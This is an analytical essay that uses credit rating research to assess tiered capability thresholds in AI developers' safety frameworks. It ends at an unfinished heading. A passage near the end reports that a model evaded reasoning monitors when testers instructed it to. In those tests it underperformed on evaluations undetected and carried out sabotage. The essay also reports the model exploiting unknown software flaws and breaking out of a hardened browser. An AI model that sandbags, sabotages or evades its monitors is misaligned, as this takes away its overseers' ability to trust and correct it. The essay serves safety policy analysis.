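# What Credit Rating Research Implies for Tiered Capability Thresholds in AI Safety Frameworks

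## Credit ratings and AI capability tiers: what is being compared

A credit rating is a grade that a specialised firm, called a credit rating agency, gives to a borrower or to a single debt such as a bond. The grade is the agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay in full and on time. Agencies have published ratings for more than a century, and economists have studied how well ratings predict repayment problems and what happens when a rating changes.

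Developers of advanced AI models have used a similar system since 2023. They publish frameworks, which are company policies for managing severe risks from their models. Most frameworks include capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability described in advance. The thresholds divide models or their abilities into a few ordered tiers, and higher tiers call for stronger safeguards against misuse or theft of a model and unauthorised actions by it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

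Credit ratings and AI capability tiers both reduce an uncertain judgement about a future bad event to a few classes, which other people then act on. This similarity is the reason to consider credit rating evidence when writing or reviewing an AI framework. How far that evidence applies depends on the details of the two systems.

### How a credit rating works

The best-known scale runs from AAA at the top through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C down to D, for default. Plus and minus signs divide most of the letter ratings further, and each step, such as the one from BBB to BBB-, is called a notch. Ratings of BBB- and above are investment grade, and those of BB+ and below are speculative grade, also called non-investment grade. The step from BBB- to BB+ is only one notch, but it matters more than the others because many investment mandates, loan contracts and regulations refer to it. For example,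 a pension fund may have to sell a bond that falls below the line, and a bank may have to hold more capital against a loan to a borrower with a poor rating.

The borrower usually pays for the rating. Until the 1970s, agencies earned their money mainly by selling ratings to investors. Now anyone can look up a rating, and the agency depends on fees from the companies it rates, which is a conflict of interest.

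Rating agencies check their ratings against actual defaults and publish the results every year. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), the agency's annual study of companies worldwide, reports that 130 of the companies that defaulted in 2024 had a rating at the start of the year. Of these, 97 were rated CCC/C, the lowest category above default. Such figures are usually summarized with the Gini ratio, which measures how well the ratings ranked the borrowers. To calculate it, an analyst orders all borrowers from worst rating to best and checks how early the defaulters appear. The ratio is 100% if all the defaulters come first and zero if they are scattered at random. For American companies over one year, S&P Global reports a ratio of 86.2% in 2024 and a weighted average of 80.7% since 1981.

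A credit rating is closer to a rank than to a forecast. A high Gini ratio shows that ratings put companies in the right order of risk, but not that a grade stands for a fixed probability of default, and in practice no grade does. In the same S&P study, 1.44% of speculative-grade companies defaulted in 2014 and 5.54% in 2020.

### Rating migration

A rating migration is a borrower's move from one rating to another. Agencies record these moves in a migration table, with one row for each grade at the start of the year and one column for each grade at the end. Each cell gives the share of borrowers that made that move. Most borrowers finish the year in the letter category where they began, so the large numbers lie along the diagonal. The last column gives the share that defaulted. The table below shows S&P Global Ratings' default rates for five recent years, with the starting grades merged into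 two.

| Grade at start of year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment grade: moved to default within the year | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| Speculative grade: moved to default within the year | 5.54% | 1.68% | 1.94% | 3.71% | 3.94% |
| All rated companies | 2.76% | 0.85% | 0.99% | 1.86% | 1.91% |

In 2024, speculative-grade companies were more than a hundred times as likely to default as investment-grade ones. From 2012 to 2024, the study counts 1,242 defaults by companies rated speculative grade at the start of the year in which they defaulted, and six by companies rated investment grade.

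Investment-grade companies fail more often than those six cases suggest, usually after being downgraded. KBRA tracked its own ratings over a longer period, from 2011 to 2025, and found 153 that ended in default, 63 of which had started as investment grade. (KBRA counts individual securities as well as issuers, so its numbers and S&P's are not directly comparable.) Ratings at the top of the scale look almost infallible over one year but much less so over a decade, because of the downgrades in between. Much of the research on ratings focuses on when downgrades happen.

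A company downgraded from investment grade is called a fallen angel, and one upgraded to investment grade is called a rising star. In a weekly note from late November 2025, S&P Global Ratings (2025) reported that FMC, an American maker of farm chemicals, had become the first fallen angel since August, and that Vallourec, a French maker of steel tubes, had become the 25th rising star of the year.

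### What the AI tiers are tiers of

A credit rating applies to a borrower or a bond. It is harder to say what an AI capability tier applies to, and three leading developers each give a different answer.

Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the term originally referred to the safeguards required at each level of capability. It also labeled models until an October 2024 revision limited it to groups of safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) uses the term only for protections now in place, such as "ASL-3 protections", which include classifiers that screen for weapons-related requests, access controls and security against theft. The policy lists four thresholds for dangerous capabilities separately, and they do not increase level by level with the ASLs. One covers help with known chemical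 and biological weapons for people with basic technical training, and another covers help with novel weapons for a well-resourced team. Anthropic plans ASL-3 protections for the first and protections "at least as strong" for the second, applied to a wider set of uses.

The other two thresholds on Anthropic's list depend on more than a model's ability. One concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, so the same model could be above the threshold in one deployment and below it in another. The other concerns automated research, and Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance at double the earlier pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brought a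 ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double the pace would bring a gain of about 81-fold.

A company can reach the threshold by this second route without any particular model meeting it, and this has now happened. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic told investors that it had reached the threshold based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. This is loosely similar to credit ratings, where agencies rate both a company as a whole and its individual bonds.

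OpenAI's tiers are levels of capability within a subject area. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold, and a model can be High in one area and below High in another. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as an ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented routes. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising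 this framework.

Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, uses five "critical capability levels". Three cover misuse (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and harmful manipulation) and two cover machine learning research. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, derives them by tracing the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of capabilities that would suffice. Version 3.1 also adds lower "tracked capability levels", which are meant to catch significant but less than severe harm. A table matches each critical level to a recommended level of security, taken from a separate scale that the research organisation RAND devised for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Google recommends a little more than RAND's level 2 for the three misuse levels, and levels 3 and 4 for the two research levels.

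So High and critical capability levels each apply to one ability, not to a model as a whole, and an ASL now applies to a model's safeguards. "An ASL-3 model" and "a Critical model" are shorthand for these narrower statements. AI tiers also differ from credit ratings in being absolute. A BB rating places a company relative to other companies, whereas OpenAI's High threshold in biology describes what a particular kind of person could do with the model's help.

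### Matching the parts

| Credit | AI frameworks | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower | Model | Loose. A borrower may keep its rating for decades; a newer model soon replaces an older one. |
| Default | Severe harm | Loose. A default has a date and a legal definition; the link from a model to a harm may be open to dispute. |
| Downgrade | Move to a higher tier | Close. Both signal more risk, although the labels run in opposite directions. |
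| Capital rule | Required safeguard | Fairly close. Both demand more protection as the assessed risk rises. |

Migration is harder to compare because in credit the same borrower changes rating, while in AI a developer usually builds a new model and finds that it belongs in a higher tier than its predecessors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a clear example. After further testing, OpenAI concluded that Astra, then awaiting release, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra became the first OpenAI model in the Critical tier for cybersecurity, while earlier models stayed in their existing tiers.

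Developers reassess models already on the market less often, but frameworks do provide for it. Google makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningfully greater abilities and the gain could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Outsiders can also reassess models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR looked back from November at the models Anthropic had in mid-July. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This is the closest AI equivalent to the late downgrades that investors complain about.

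Rating agencies defend their grades with counts of defaults, whereas AI developers defend their thresholds with threat models, which are reasoned accounts of how harm could occur. Any lesson drawn from credit ratings is therefore an argument by analogy, and four differences limit that analogy.

### Four differences

**Severe harms are too rare to calibrate AI tiers against.** OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and notes that safeguards may have to address harms that have never occurred. The record is almost certain to be thin, because OpenAI tracks a capability only if it threatens something that people could not already do with the tools of 2021. Suppose each model in a tier had a 1% chance per year of contributing to such a harm. If twenty of these models ran for a year, the chance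 of seeing no harm would be 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. Concluding with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1% would take about 300 model-years without a severe harm, and more if the models shared the same weaknesses. By comparison, the 2024 default figures imply that S&P observes about 3,300 speculative-grade companies every year. The agencies have a milder form of the same problem at the safe end of the scale, where six defaults in thirteen years are too few to test the ten separate ratings from AAA to BBB- well.

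**Frontier AI capability mostly rises, while credit quality moves both ways.** Upgrades at KBRA have outnumbered downgrades by about 2.5 to 1 since 2011, and S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up* reports that defaults fell by 19% worldwide in 2025. A rating agency has to judge whether a borrower's trouble will pass, but a developer whose model nears a threshold has little reason to expect its next model to be weaker. Safeguards can still loosen when capability hasn't fallen, because developers set the thresholds. Google allows for less security than it recommends if other public models have similar abilities and weaker protection. In 2024 Anthropic changed its threshold for autonomous replication to a checkpoint, having decided that abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

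**Developers mostly set their own tiers.** At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Borrowers pay rating agencies, but an agency is a separate firm with other clients and a reputation to lose. AI developers are more like large banks that, with their regulator's permission, use their own estimates of default risk to calculate how much capital they must hold. Outside review of AI developers is growing, but reviewers do not set the tier, and the developer may control what the public learns of their reasons. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could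 still publish its overall conclusions. Anthropic writes that third parties should probably decide which safety arguments are adequate.

**Credit ratings inform loan pricing, while AI capability tiers trigger safeguards.** A lender who sees a B rating can still make the loan and charge more interest, and thousands of companies operate for years with speculative-grade ratings. If the rating is wrong, the loan is mispriced, and a lender with many loans can absorb the loss. An AI developer cannot offset a dangerous capability by charging more. It either has adequate safeguards or lacks them, and for its Critical tier OpenAI prescribes a halt to further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a model is placed in too low a tier, the harm falls mainly on people who have no contract with the developer. Evidence on rules triggered by ratings, such as capital requirements and forced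 sales, is therefore more useful for AI frameworks than evidence on bond prices. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a bank cannot opt out of its capital rule, while Anthropic, since rewriting its framework in February 2026, no longer commits to adopting the full industry-wide safeguards if its competitors don't.

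## How many tiers to use, and what grouping loses

Credit agencies use many more tiers than AI developers. S&P's scale has more than twenty steps, while OpenAI's thresholds create three classes in each subject area (below High, High and Critical). Using fewer tiers loses more information, but the loss is smaller than it may seem, and some of that information was never reliable or useful.

### The arithmetic of grouping

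Suppose a dangerous ability is measured from 0 to 100 and models are spread evenly along that scale. Someone who knows nothing about a model will guess 50. The average squared error of that guess, called the variance, is 100²/12, or about 833. Its square root gives a typical error of about 29 points.

Now divide the scale into two equal tiers. Someone who learns that the model is in the upper tier will guess 75. The true score could still be anywhere from 50 to 100, so the remaining variance is 50²/12, or about 208, a quarter of the original. With k equal tiers, each covers 1/k of the scale. Variance grows with the square of the width, so grouping loses 1/k² of the original variance.

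| Equal tiers | Share of variance lost | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 28.9 |
| 2 | 25% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 11.1% | 9.6 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 7.2 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 1.4 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few tiers. Moving from one tier to two recovers 75% of the variance, while moving from four to twenty recovers only 6%.

The result depends on models being spread evenly. If ten competing models all score between 55 and 70, a four-tier scale puts them all in the same tier, and the tier doesn't show how they differ.

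### Measurement error and decisions

The table also applies only if the assessor knows each model's true score. Suppose instead that tests have a typical error of 10 points. Away from the ends of the scale, the variance from testing and the variance from grouping add together. An assessor using four tiers would then have a typical error of 12.3 points, compared with 10.4 for ten tiers, 10.1 for twenty and 10 for the raw score. Using more than about ten tiers would therefore reduce the error by almost nothing.

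Narrower tiers also produce more wrong labels. With the same 10-point error, a model that belongs in a middle tier would land in the right one about two times in three if there were four tiers, but only about one time in five if there were twenty.

At the safe end of the credit rating scale, defaults are often too rare to tell adjacent grades apart. Schuermann and Hanson (2004), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default*, examined 22 years of S&P ratings for 6,776 American borrowers, with 842 defaults. They resampled the rating histories 10,000 times to see how far chance alone could move each grade's estimated default rate. The ranges for A+, A and A- overlapped almost completely, and in 32% of the samples BBB- came out safer than BBB, although it is the worse grade. Merging the plus and minus notches into whole grades helped only a little, because AA and A still largely overlapped, and Schuermann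 and Hanson considered even four investment grades "optimistic". Among speculative-grade companies, where defaults are common, B+, B and B- separated clearly.

Fine grades are hard to validate because few highly rated companies default. By a common rule of thumb, an analyst needs to expect about ten defaults in a grade before estimating its default rate with any confidence. For a grade with a 0.1% annual rate, roughly that of BBB, this requires 10,000 company-years of data. S&P's ratings supplied only slightly more than that in 22 years. An A+ company may be safer than an A- company, and an analyst may have good grounds for thinking so, but the default record can't confirm it.

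AI developers have no comparable record of severe harms, so they base their tiers on tests of what a model can do. These tests mostly err by underestimating the model. OpenAI treats any one-time test of a frontier model as a lower bound on its abilities, because better tools and techniques can later get more out of the same model. A framework with ten narrow tiers would therefore tend to place models too low, and the precise labels would hide the error.

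Losing detail matters only if the detail would have changed what somebody did. A developer with only two sets of safeguards, ordinary and strengthened, needs one boundary. If that boundary is in the right place, a score out of 100 would lead to the same safeguards. Lenders can use almost any extra detail, because they can adjust the interest rate to match. This difference is the strongest reason for AI frameworks to have fewer tiers than rating agencies do.

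But other people may need the detail. A hospital choosing software, a government planning its cyber defences and a rival developer comparing safeguards make different decisions, and tier boundaries that suit one company's release process may not suit them.

### Were credit ratings weak because they were coarse?

*Credit Ratings and Credit Risk* (Hilscher and Wilson, 2009) compared corporate ratings with a simple model that uses only public financial information. The model was better than the ratings at predicting which companies would fail. One could take this as proof that the ratings had too few steps.

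The ratings' weakness probably came less from grouping than from what the agencies put into the grades or how slowly they changed them. If companies were spread evenly along a scale of 21 equal steps, about as many as S&P uses, grouping would lose only 0.23% of the variance. Sorting the model's forecasts into 21 such groups should therefore leave them almost as accurate.

Grouping loses much more when there are only a few groups. Two equal groups lose about a hundred times as much as 21 do, and four lose nearly thirty times as much. An AI framework with two or three tiers can therefore lose a good deal just because it has so few.

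Hilscher and Wilson's other main finding helps explain why investors still valued the ratings. A company's rating was related to its "failure beta", which is how much its risk of failure rose when failures were rising generally. Lenders care about this because they can easily absorb a few isolated defaults, but many at once can ruin them. Failure beta was also related to the extra return that investors demanded and to the price of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. A rating thus mixed a company's own chance of failing with its tendency to fail alongside others, and Hilscher and Wilson concluded that no single measure could capture both.

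A capability tier can mix quantities in the same way. Two models might give a novice equal help with a known pathogen, while one runs inside a few monitored laboratories and anyone can download the other. More tiers on a single scale of ability would not record that difference. If a framework has room for one more item of information, a separate rating for exposure may be more useful than another capability tier.

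### What happened when Moody's split its grades

More direct evidence on the value of finer tiers comes from 26 April 1982, when Moody's refined its ratings for the first time in 73 years. It attached the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to most of its letter grades, so that a company rated A became an A1, A2 or A3. Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, point out that Moody's relabelled all the bonds at once and without warning, and that nothing about the companies themselves had changed. This makes the change a useful experiment, because any reaction had to come from the labels.

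Investors did react. *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes* (Liu, Seyyed and Smith, 1999) found a statistically significant change in the yields of bonds that received the lower labels. Kliger and Sarig found that when a label was better than expected, the company's debt gained value and its shares lost value, while the company's total value stayed about the same. This would be expected if investors learned only about risk. Shareholders gain from risk because they keep the profits if a gamble succeeds and can lose no more than their stake if it fails, while lenders bear much of the loss.

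Tang (2009), in *Information asymmetry and firms' credit market access*, compared companies at the top of their old grade with those at the bottom. Bond yields before the change partly predicted which label a company would get, so investors had already guessed part of the difference. Even so, borrowing costs fell further for companies with the better labels. These companies also issued more debt, invested more and grew faster than companies with the worse labels. Rules tied to the investment-grade line can't explain the results, because the split took place inside existing grades and no company crossed that line.

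Moody's already had nine letter grades in 1982. By the calculation above, nine equal tiers lose about 1.2% of the variance, yet recovering some of that lost information changed how much companies borrowed and invested. The calculation understates the effect of grouping because companies were not spread evenly over the nine grades and because lenders could act on small differences by adjusting their prices.

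The 1982 evidence is a better argument for releasing AI test results than for adding tiers of safeguards, because developers can publish the detail without adding tiers. Before 1982, Moody's analysts presumably could tell a strong A from a weak one, but investors had to guess. AI developers likewise have test results that are more detailed than a label such as "below High". Outsiders probably have less to guess from than bond traders did, because no market price reflects how dangerous a model is.

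Grouping can also change how people see the things in a group. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, studied John Moody's first bond ratings, published in 1909. When a bond's grade was worse than its yield had implied, the yield rose by 14 to 26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or about 3% to 5% of the average yield. Within months, newspapers were printing tables of bonds with the same grade but different yields and recommending trades between them. Bernstein and colleagues infer that investors had quickly come to see bonds with the same grade as equally risky. Yield differences within each grade therefore shrank, though some of them may have reflected real differences in risk.

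### Arguments for coarse grades

Economists have proposed several reasons why rating agencies don't use a continuous scale, even if finer grades carry more information. Two of these reasons would support coarse AI tiers if they applied to AI.

#### Coarse grades as a limit on exaggeration

Goel and Thakor (2015), in *Information reliability and welfare*, model a rating agency that cares about both borrowers, who want high ratings, and investors, who want accurate ones. The agency therefore wants to inflate ratings a little, but prefers an honest rating to a very inflated one. It can issue any rating without direct penalty, and investors cannot verify it, which economists call a cheap-talk game. On a fine scale, the agency would raise every rating slightly, investors would expect this, and the exact grades would lose their meaning. On a coarse scale, the smallest lie is a whole grade, which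 is more inflation than the agency wants. Coarse grades are therefore credible, although Goel and Thakor still count the lost detail as a loss to society.

A textbook version of the game, simpler than Goel and Thakor's, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a developer knows its model's score on a scale from 0 to 100 and wants the public to believe a score 5 points lower, and the public knows about this bias. Even this small bias limits the developer to at most three believable tiers, running from 0 to 53, from 53 to 87 and from 87 to 100. For example, a developer whose model scores 60 would like the public to believe 55. If it reported the lowest tier, the public would assume about 27, which is further from 55 than the 70 they assume for the middle tier, so the developer does better by truthfully reporting the middle tier.

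Parts of this fit a developer that grades itself. A low tier lets the developer release sooner and spend less on safeguards, but it also has a reputation to protect. It may sometimes prefer a high tier, since a dangerous ability is also evidence of a powerful product. However, the coarse tiers in these models keep the sender honest only if their boundaries fall in particular places. In the example, the boundary is at 53, where a developer is indifferent between the two labels. A framework's author has to put the boundary where the danger begins according to the threat model, and a developer at that point is unlikely to be indifferent.

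Tying safeguards to tiers strengthens the incentive to understate a model's capability near a threshold. If stronger safeguards become compulsory at 50, a developer whose model scores 51 can avoid them by scoring it two points lower. Coarse tiers remove this incentive for models in the middle of a tier but concentrate it near the boundaries.

Goel and Thakor's argument also depends on the rater having information that nobody else can verify. Outside evaluators can rerun many of the tests on an AI model, at least if the developer gives them access. When they rerun the tests, a precise score can be credible without coarse tiers.

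Kovbasyuk's *Seller-paid Ratings* (2022) supports the same conclusion with a model in which a seller pays the agency that rates its product. Secret payments tend to be larger for high ratings, which makes the ratings coarse. If the payments are public, ratings can be precise enough to reveal everything the agency knows. A developer doesn't pay itself for a rating, but it does earn revenue from an earlier release, and it rarely publishes how much money depends on a classification. On this account, coarse tiers result from a hidden interest, and disclosing that interest is the better remedy.

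#### Coarse grades as a subsidy

Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor (2024), in *Can information imprecision be valuable?*, argue that coarse ratings can make society better off even when the agency is honest and more precise ratings would cost nothing extra. They assume three types of company. Good companies are worth financing, bad ones never are, and intermediate ones are worth financing only if they make a costly effort that lenders cannot see.

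This example illustrates the argument with invented figures that satisfy their assumptions, and it leaves out the agency's fee. Every project costs $1 million and returns $2 million if it succeeds. Good companies succeed 80% of the time and bad ones 10%. Intermediate companies succeed 40% of the time, or 60% if the owner makes an effort that costs them $100,000.

With precise ratings, even if the owner of an intermediate company makes the effort, a lender needs a repayment of $1.67 million to break even. Success then leaves the owner with $333,000. The effort raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, which is worth about $67,000 to the owner. That is less than the effort costs, so the owner doesn't make it. Lenders foresee this and refuse the loan.

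Now suppose the agency gives the same grade to good and intermediate companies, which are equal in number. Lenders then require each company to repay $1.43 million. An intermediate owner keeps $571,000 after a success, so raising the chance of success by 20 percentage points is worth $114,000, enough to justify the effort. Good companies are worse off, because a precise rating would have let them repay only $1.25 million, but more of the worthwhile projects go ahead.

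This result fails if the agency's fee is too high. The subsidy then no longer induces the effort, and intermediate companies may still get loans for projects that lose money on average, which Biswas and colleagues call the "dark side" of coarseness. They also find that when precision costs nothing, an unregulated agency, which has no reason of its own to serve society, chooses precise ratings although coarse ones would be better.

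Very little of this applies to AI frameworks. The benefit comes from a shared interest rate, through which good companies subsidise the effort of intermediate ones. Models in the same tier share no price. If they share safeguards strong enough for the most capable of them, the weaker models carry an extra burden, and their developer gets no incentive to make them safer. Biswas and colleagues also assume that the agency commits to a rating policy and follows it honestly, but a developer grading itself may not be honest.

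Practical reasons support a small number of AI tiers better than either theory does. Developers have few distinct sets of safeguards to choose between, and their tests are too imprecise for fine distinctions.

### OpenAI's removal of two levels

OpenAI applied roughly this reasoning in April 2025. Its original framework had four levels (low, medium, high and critical), and Version 2 kept only high and critical. OpenAI explained that the lower two were "not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work".

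Merging the bottom two levels lost information. If the four original levels had covered equal parts of the scale, they would have lost 6.25% of the variance, and the merger would have raised the loss to 15.6%. All of the increase comes from models below High. This doesn't affect OpenAI's own choice of safeguards, and a level that triggers no action can do harm by suggesting a precision that nobody needs.

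For everyone else, a move from low to medium was a simple public sign that a model was getting closer to danger. "Below High" now covers both a model with no relevant ability and one just short of the threshold. Bernstein and colleagues' evidence from 1909 suggests that people may soon treat these two models as equivalent.

OpenAI's framework partly makes up for the loss of the old labels. The company plans to publish its capability evaluations for major releases, although it may redact or summarise them. It also starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before making any formal decision. Readers who follow the evaluations closely may therefore learn more than they would have from the old labels, though those who look only at the tier learn less.

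Google, by contrast, has added tracked levels below its critical ones. These are useful if Google tests more often or starts preparing stronger security when a model reaches one. If it does neither, they are like OpenAI's old "medium" level.

### The tier with no upper limit

Merging tiers at the bottom of the scale loses detail about models that are probably safe. The top tier, Critical, loses detail about the most dangerous models because it groups together every model above its threshold, however far above.

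Credit scales have less of this difficulty because a probability of default can't exceed 100%, and companies in the lowest grades soon either recover or default. But developers can keep replacing AI models with more capable ones. For example, one of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in self-improvement is several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. A lab progressing at fifty times the 2024 pace would get the same label.

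This has become a practical problem in cybersecurity. When OpenAI placed Astra in the Critical tier, it reported that the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score has the same weakness as an open-ended tier, because a stronger model could not score higher. OpenAI was also concerned that the test material might have leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. While working on that version, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI expects the models after Astra to "demand more of us", but the Critical tier, as currently defined, cannot show how much more.

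The open-ended tier is workable because OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, rather than a fixed list of protections. A more capable model will need stronger safeguards to meet the same standard. But once every new frontier model is Critical, the label no longer helps to choose safeguards, and the choice depends entirely on OpenAI's judgement of what is sufficient for each model.

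That judgement may get harder as models improve within the tier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released Astra, describes monitoring the model's written reasoning as an added layer of protection, but also reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall, and has seen these problems mainly under adversarial instructions. Still, a safeguard adequate for the first Critical model could fail for a later one, with no change of tier to prompt a review.

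The simplest remedy is to define another threshold before models reach the current top one. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical, but in September 2026 it applied the two conditions from the 2025 version to Astra. A new threshold should mark a change in what the developer has to do, as the lower ones are meant to. Based on OpenAI's findings about monitoring, it could go at the point where a model can reliably evade the monitors that its safeguards depend on.

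## Whether a continuous estimate could replace or accompany the tier

One way to keep up with improving models is to add thresholds. Another is to report a continuous estimate, a number on a fine scale, so that a more capable model can always get a higher score. Lenders have such estimates as well as ratings, and their experience shows the conditions an estimate must meet before anyone can rely on it.

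### Where default probabilities come from

In credit, the continuous estimate is usually a probability of default, such as 0.8% over the next year. Many models start from market prices. Suppose a company owes $70 million and its share price implies that its assets are worth $100 million. If the value of those assets typically moves by $15 million in a year, it would have to fall by two typical yearly moves to reach the level of the debt, so the company's "distance to default" is 2. If asset values followed a normal distribution, a fall at least that large would happen in about 2.3% of years.

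Real companies don't default at exactly that rate, so analysts look up how often companies with a distance of 2 went on to default and correct the formula to match. They can do this because thousands of companies have share prices and enough of them have defaulted. Share prices also keep the estimate up to date.

The Credit Research Initiative at the National University of Singapore calculates default probabilities in roughly this way. In American data starting in the early 1990s, limiting the risk in bond portfolios with these probabilities instead of Moody's ratings mostly reduced losses from defaults that could matter to the financial system as a whole. This held even for investors who exploited the limit by favouring companies whose risk rises most in a general downturn.

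Using both measures could produce better results than using either alone. Ratings presumably contain something that share prices miss, since they did not fall behind the probabilities in predicting defaults over longer periods. (Hilscher and Wilson found that they did, but counted events such as delistings that the agencies don't treat as defaults.)

This is evidence for putting an estimate beside the tier if the estimate is as good as a default probability. No AI measure has been checked against a comparable record of outcomes. The available ones measure abilities, or something related to abilities, and each has different flaws.

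### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and has the model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people needed, and the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the leading models' horizon doubled in four months.

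In March, METR (2026) reported that its set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that its horizon estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. A model with an estimated horizon of 10 hours might have a true horizon anywhere from 5 to 20 hours. At one doubling every four months, that range covers eight months of progress.

The estimate becomes less reliable when models can do most of the tasks, because locating the curve's 50% point requires failures. METR noted in January that its set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an extreme example for the narrower ability of answering without first writing out any reasoning. Astra's estimated horizon was 150 minutes on the existing short-answer tasks, but fell to about 19 minutes when the calculation included ten sets of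 imaginary longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all.

METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A long horizon on tasks with checkable answers may therefore not predict performance well on work that needs judgement. The horizon could help with a threshold for automated AI research, but it is little help in assessing whether a model could assist with a biological weapon.

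### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where different pupils may sit different papers. It assigns each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses them so that this formula fits the observed scores as closely as possible:

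expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because all the benchmarks share one scale, analysts can estimate a model's ability from whichever ones it has been tested on. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that Anthropic introduced its own version of the index in its framework evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview.

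Epoch AI scores Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5, with the low end of its range at 159.3. It scores GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, at 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9. The 0.8-point gap between the two models is much smaller than the uncertainty about either score. Epoch AI's trend for leading models is a rise of 16.6 points a year, so GPT-5.5 Pro's range spans about four months of progress.

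This range is narrower than the time horizon's, but the index measures general ability, so two models with a score of 160 could differ greatly in how accurately they answer questions about viruses. The scale also has no natural unit and no fixed relation to harm, so there is no way to work out which score should trigger stronger safeguards.

### Dangerous-capability tests and saturation

Tests of dangerous capabilities are closer to what a framework needs because their tasks resemble steps in the threat model. The result is often the share of tasks the AI model completes. If it completes 10 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks is about 27% to 73%.

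Such tests also become saturated, meaning that strong models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting their scores.

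A test becomes less useful for estimating ability as a model's score approaches 100%. Under the index formula, the same small gain in ability raises the score about 25 times as much at 50% as at 99%. At 100%, every ability above a certain level fits the result about equally well.

GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench therefore put no upper bound on its skill at exploiting known software flaws. Nor could the score settle Astra's tier, because the Critical threshold concerns flaws that nobody has found yet. On OpenAI's replacement test, built from newer flaws, Astra ran code of its choice on the target much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

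OpenAI also relied on expert-led assessments, in which Astra broke through the protections of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. These descriptive findings have no scale, but they match the threshold's wording much better than a score of 100% does.

### The dispute over perplexity

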